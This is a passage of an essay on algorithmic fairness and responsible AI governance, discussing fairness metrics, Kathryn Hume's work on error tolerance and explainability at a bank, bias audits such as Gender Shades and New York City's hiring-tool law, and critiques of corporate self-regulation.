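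His best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could satisfy demographic parity without predicting job performance. In other cases, people mostly needed a way to appeal, as in the Netherlands, where an automated system for accusing people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

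Narayanan wants to keep fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the wider system, but says developers should never treat them as constraints. This is his main disagreement with Kearns and Roth, since Kearns also says that algorithms cannot solve social problems. The value-judgement view is compatible with either position, because people can argue about values when setting a constraint or when interpreting a diagnosis.

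The central question is whether improving a fairness statistic improves people's lives, and there is little evidence on it. ProPublica's figures do not include how many defendants judges detained because of a COMPAS score, so they can't be used to measure how much harm the false positives did. Narayanan selected the cases he uses as evidence, and he lists some that went the other way. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool over concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes. The 2026 experiment on consumer credit records described earlier measured the gap between groups in a data set and did not follow any borrowers. The 2025 contributions from Hu and from Babic and Johnson King are philosophical arguments.

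Narayanan's objection is probably weaker for lending than for hiring. A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, so it can check that its model works, and a flag often leads directly to a refusal. His warning about constraints still applies. A lender required to equalise false positive rates could comply by refusing 90 more good borrowers in group B. If it used the gap as a diagnostic instead, it would have reason to ask why so many people in group A default and whether its own loan terms are part of the cause.

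## Responsible AI as product and governance work

Kathryn Hume's approach to responsible AI starts from decisions that data scientists cannot make themselves. A data scientist can point out that a lender's loan terms are part of the problem, for example, but only the people who set the terms can change them. In her 2017 essay on TOPBOTS, Hume wrote that senior managers have to decide how much uncertainty the company will tolerate, where it must know why a model gave its answer, and where accuracy and speed matter more. She added that there is an "art" to working out where to keep a person involved in decisions that a model could make alone.

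She wrote this in a passage about jobs and automation, several pages before she turned to bias. Applying it to fairness therefore partly extends her argument, although her later work at a bank suggests she would accept the extension.

### Setting a tolerance for error

In the 2021 interview with Gradient Dissent, Hume described a case in which managers had to set such a tolerance. Her team at the Royal Bank of Canada built a tool that predicts a customer's payments over the next seven days and warns of upcoming bills, so the customer can move money in time. Hume had first imagined six-month forecasts, but the business side wanted one week. It would also have liked the forecasts to be right every time, which machine learning cannot guarantee. The two sides discussed how different wrong predictions would affect the customer and agreed on an acceptable starting standard. For pre-approved payments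 such as subscriptions, Hume recalled, the tool predicted the date to within three days about 98% of the time, and exactly 88% or 89% of the time. Loan payments and transfers between people were harder to predict.

A reminder that arrives a day early does little damage, so an error rate that is acceptable in a model that schedules reminders would be much harder to defend in one that refuses loans.

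The executives had also made a more basic choice about what the forecasts were for. Banks charge overdraft fees, so a bank could have kept quiet and collected them. Hume said the executives thought that helping customers would do more for loyalty. A fairness test on the model would not have addressed this choice, because a bank could use the same accurate forecast for either purpose. But we can't tell from this example what the executives would have done if they had expected that helping customers would lose the bank money.

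In a spring 2018 interview with Eric Boduch, host of the podcast *Product Love*, Hume said product managers should first ask whether they need AI, since ordinary rules are often enough. This advice is useful for fairness too, because people can read a short list of lending rules and argue about them.

In her 2017 essay, Hume wants a person in the loop to produce the data that a company needs for later automation. People who worry about bias usually want the person there as a safeguard, and the two purposes can conflict. Suppose a loan officer reviews every applicant the model flags and nearly always agrees with it. The officer's decisions then become training data, and the next model learns the first one's mistakes, now approved by a person. To work as a safeguard, the officer needs enough time and information to disagree, and the authority to overrule the model.

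Hume has described arrangements closer to a safeguard. She wanted chatbots to pass confusing requests to a person, and she told Boduch about a project at Fast Forward Labs in which software alerted the human operator of a surgical robot at the riskiest moments of an operation. But the system also recorded data that was meant to make the operator unnecessary in the long term.

### When a model should explain itself

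Hume used consumer credit as an example of a decision that needs an explanation. She said accuracy and speed matter more than an explanation in a self-driving car, which has to make the right choice quickly to save lives.

American law supports the credit example. Fast Forward Labs (2017) pointed out a few months later that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a person's credit score. This is hard to do if the score comes from a deep neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of calculation. The company, which was promoting its own report on new research at the time, added that this research had made such disclosure possible.

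The computer scientist Ed Felten's comments in a discussion below Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017) support the other half of Hume's contrast. He wrote that people can sometimes estimate a system's error rate well enough to rely on it without understanding how it works. Developers can also build a system that monitors its own errors and shuts down or switches to a simpler method if errors start to rise.

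Lenders and carmakers can both count their errors, but I think it makes sense to demand more of lenders because of what people can do with the answer.

A passenger mainly wants to arrive safely, while a refused applicant may want to correct a mistake in the file, pay down a particular debt or contest the decision, all of which require reasons. But after a fatal crash, the victim's family will also want to know why it happened.

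Hume's framing assumes that companies often face a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes a test of many kinds of model on nearly 100 datasets. About 70% of the time, a more explainable model could do the job without losing accuracy. A lender should therefore have to demonstrate the trade-off on its own data before using it as an excuse.

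At the bank, Hume saw a strong need for transparent models in work that regulators monitored, such as calculating the risk of assets. She said many of the bank's models were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and that some of the credit work used XGBoost, which adds up the results of many trees. A person can follow a small tree from top to bottom but not hundreds of trees added together, so the bank would need additional tools to explain its XGBoost models.

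Even a good explanation can leave bias hidden. If a spa owner is told that her type of business counted against her application, the reason may be true, but she won't learn from it that the same input mostly affects women. Someone has to compare many applicants to find that out.

A company may also be unable to explain decisions that are apparently legal. In 2019 a woman received one-twentieth of her husband's credit limit on Apple's credit card, and the company's representatives could only tell her that it was "just the algorithm". New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

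### From principles to a release process

In her 2018 white paper, Hume tried to turn such concerns into routine work. TWIML describes the paper as a framework for online retailers and other consumer businesses, and Georgian emphasises examining ethical issues while a team is still building the system. That timing matters because a team can drop an input or abandon a product much more easily before customers depend on it.

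*Principles in Action*, a playbook from the Vector Institute, where Hume now works, follows the same general idea. Its five stages give a sense of what such a process involves, though the framework is not hers. The table applies them to the lender. The question about whether AI is needed comes from the playbook, and the other questions and the grounds for stopping are illustrations.

| Stage | Question for the lender | Who could answer | Reason to stop |
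|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Do we need AI for this? | Product manager | Simple rules predict default equally well |
| Development | Does an input stand in for race or sex? | Data scientists and lending staff | A strong proxy adds little accuracy |
| Testing | How many good borrowers in each group does the model flag? | A team that did not build it | The gap exceeds a limit that managers set beforehand |
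| Deployment | Can refused applicants get reasons and a review? | Head of lending | Nobody has time to handle appeals |
| Post-deployment | Have the error rates changed? | The independent testers | The gap has grown past the limit |

The last column is the hardest to put into practice. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not be the only person who can delay the launch. Managers also have to set the limit in the testing row before they see the results, since otherwise they can easily choose one that the model meets.

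When Hume discussed the bank's fairness tests in 2021, she mentioned a group called Enterprise Model Risk Management. The commitments RBC Borealis has published are broader. In *Advancing responsible AI adoption*, the lab states that all AI systems must meet requirements for testing, validation and monitoring, and that a Responsible AI Centre of Excellence acts as the bank's AI committee. The lab doesn't report there how many models these checks have changed or stopped.

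Models from outside suppliers are particularly difficult because the bank may not know how they work. In RBC Borealis' *Breaking Down Silos with Responsible AI*, research team leader Christopher Srinivasa says the lab is looking for other ways to explain them, such as measuring how important each input is.

Srinivasa also describes fAux, a test of individual fairness that the lab developed. It uses gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. The tester trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs, then compares its gradients with those of the lender's model. If both models respond to the same inputs, the lender's model may be treating people differently because of that attribute.

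One simple way to compare two gradients, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In an invented example, a model has two inputs, income and a code for spas. Its gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), so predicted risk falls with income and rises with the spa code. The second model predicts whether the owner is a woman and responds only to the spa code, so its gradient is (0, 1). The cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, a strong overlap. If the lender retrains its model and the gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.1), the cosine drops to about 0.16. Like FairML, the test requires some data on the protected attribute, here to train the second model.

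A company can have such tools and still use them badly. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) identified 24 dimensions of an organisation's maturity from interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. This work at Microsoft supports Hume's view that responsible AI depends on much more than technique. However, a company could improve its practices without making its outcomes fairer. A lender, for example, might still refuse as many good borrowers as before.

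### Whether fear for reputation is enough

Hume predicted in 2017 that AI ethics would develop like information security, where fear of a damaged reputation pushed companies to act. The Gender Shades audit is a good test of that prediction. Joy Buolamwini tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 1,270 images of politicians from African and Nordic countries, and found high error rates on dark-skinned women. As VRROOM explains, she could run the audit because the programs were publicly available.

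An outsider found these errors in products that companies had already released. Any checks the companies ran beforehand either missed the errors or did not stop the release.

Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit in 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. On the original set of photographs, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from nearly 35% to about 17%, still far above the 3.46% in the company's own test. Microsoft's had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%. Amazon and Kairos misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Hume's forecast was fairly accurate here, at least for companies that an audit names. Their competitors apparently did much less in response to the same public warning.

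Bias in lending is harder to expose in this way, because nobody outside a bank can put 1,270 test applicants through its credit model, and most companies keep such models and their training data secret. Hume's comparison with information security also leaves out the law. By 2017 most American states required companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, so the companies feared publicity partly because they had a legal duty to disclose. A bank has no similar duty to disclose that its model wrongly refuses more women than men.

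Companies also have a reputational reason to advertise their ethics. *Integrate.ai secures new equity investment from TELUS Ventures* (2019), a press release from shortly after Hume left the company, promotes an "ethical AI" software platform. Customers who can't examine a model have trouble telling whether such claims reflect careful work or just marketing.

In a survey for the Royal Bank of Canada, 92% of companies using AI or analytics had concerns about dealing with its ethical challenges, but only just over half had someone responsible for ethical development. These figures suggest that companies often worry about the ethics of AI without making anyone responsible for it.

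### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool predicts job performance, which was Arvind Narayanan's complaint about such audits.

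Lucas Wright and colleagues organised a check of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that it had found 18 published audit reports and 13 published notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

Enforcement has been weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

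Buolamwini could test the face analysis programs herself, while a job applicant may never learn that a tool was used and so has nothing to complain about. Because of this difference, the two cases don't show that publicity works and law doesn't. A stronger version of the law would let inspectors decide which tools it covers.

### The objection to self-regulation

Critics argue that companies should not be setting these standards. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, treats the responsible AI movement as self-regulation similar to corporate social responsibility. She argues that the movement sets the terms of the debate and legitimises itself by deciding what "responsibility" means. She notes that its supporters tend to offer "transparency" where public law would provide notice or access to information, and "explainable" decisions where the law would require justifiable reasons.

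A company that values explainability may choose to tell a refused borrower why it made its decision, but the borrower can insist on reasons if they have a legal right to them. Similarly, managers could cancel the reviews and appeals in the lender's release process in a bad year unless borrowers have a legal right to them.

Raso is mainly concerned with government, where people often can't switch to another provider. Someone refused by one bank can try another, although this helps less if the other banks use similar models. Raso also rejects the idea that the movement is purely private, because public agencies fund parts of it and governments borrow from its principles.

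Hume's own remarks partly support the critics. She told Boduch that the consent users give to companies' data policies is "kind of a legal fiction". In the same conversation she advised product managers to collect new data on what users do by adding a widget or pixel to their products. She recognised that users had little real say, but her advice still left the decision with the company.

The law depends on the kind of internal work Hume recommends. A bank can't accurately tell applicants why it refused them unless its staff have recorded how the model works, and a regulator can't check error rates that nobody has measured. Banks are used to such work. Dominique Payette, who led responsible AI strategy at RBC Borealis, pointed out that they have used and governed models for years.

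Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, is now extending that tradition. In September 2025 it published a new version of E-23, its guideline on model risk, which explicitly covers AI and machine learning models and takes effect in May 2027. Until then, the bank will rely more on its internal controls. The supervisor's main task is to keep financial institutions sound, so it may worry less about a model that predicts defaults well but wrongly refuses more women than about one that loses money.

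Customers can also complain under the Canadian Human Rights Act, which forbids banks to discriminate in the services they provide. But a spa owner would first need a reason to suspect the model, and the bank holds the records that could provide one.
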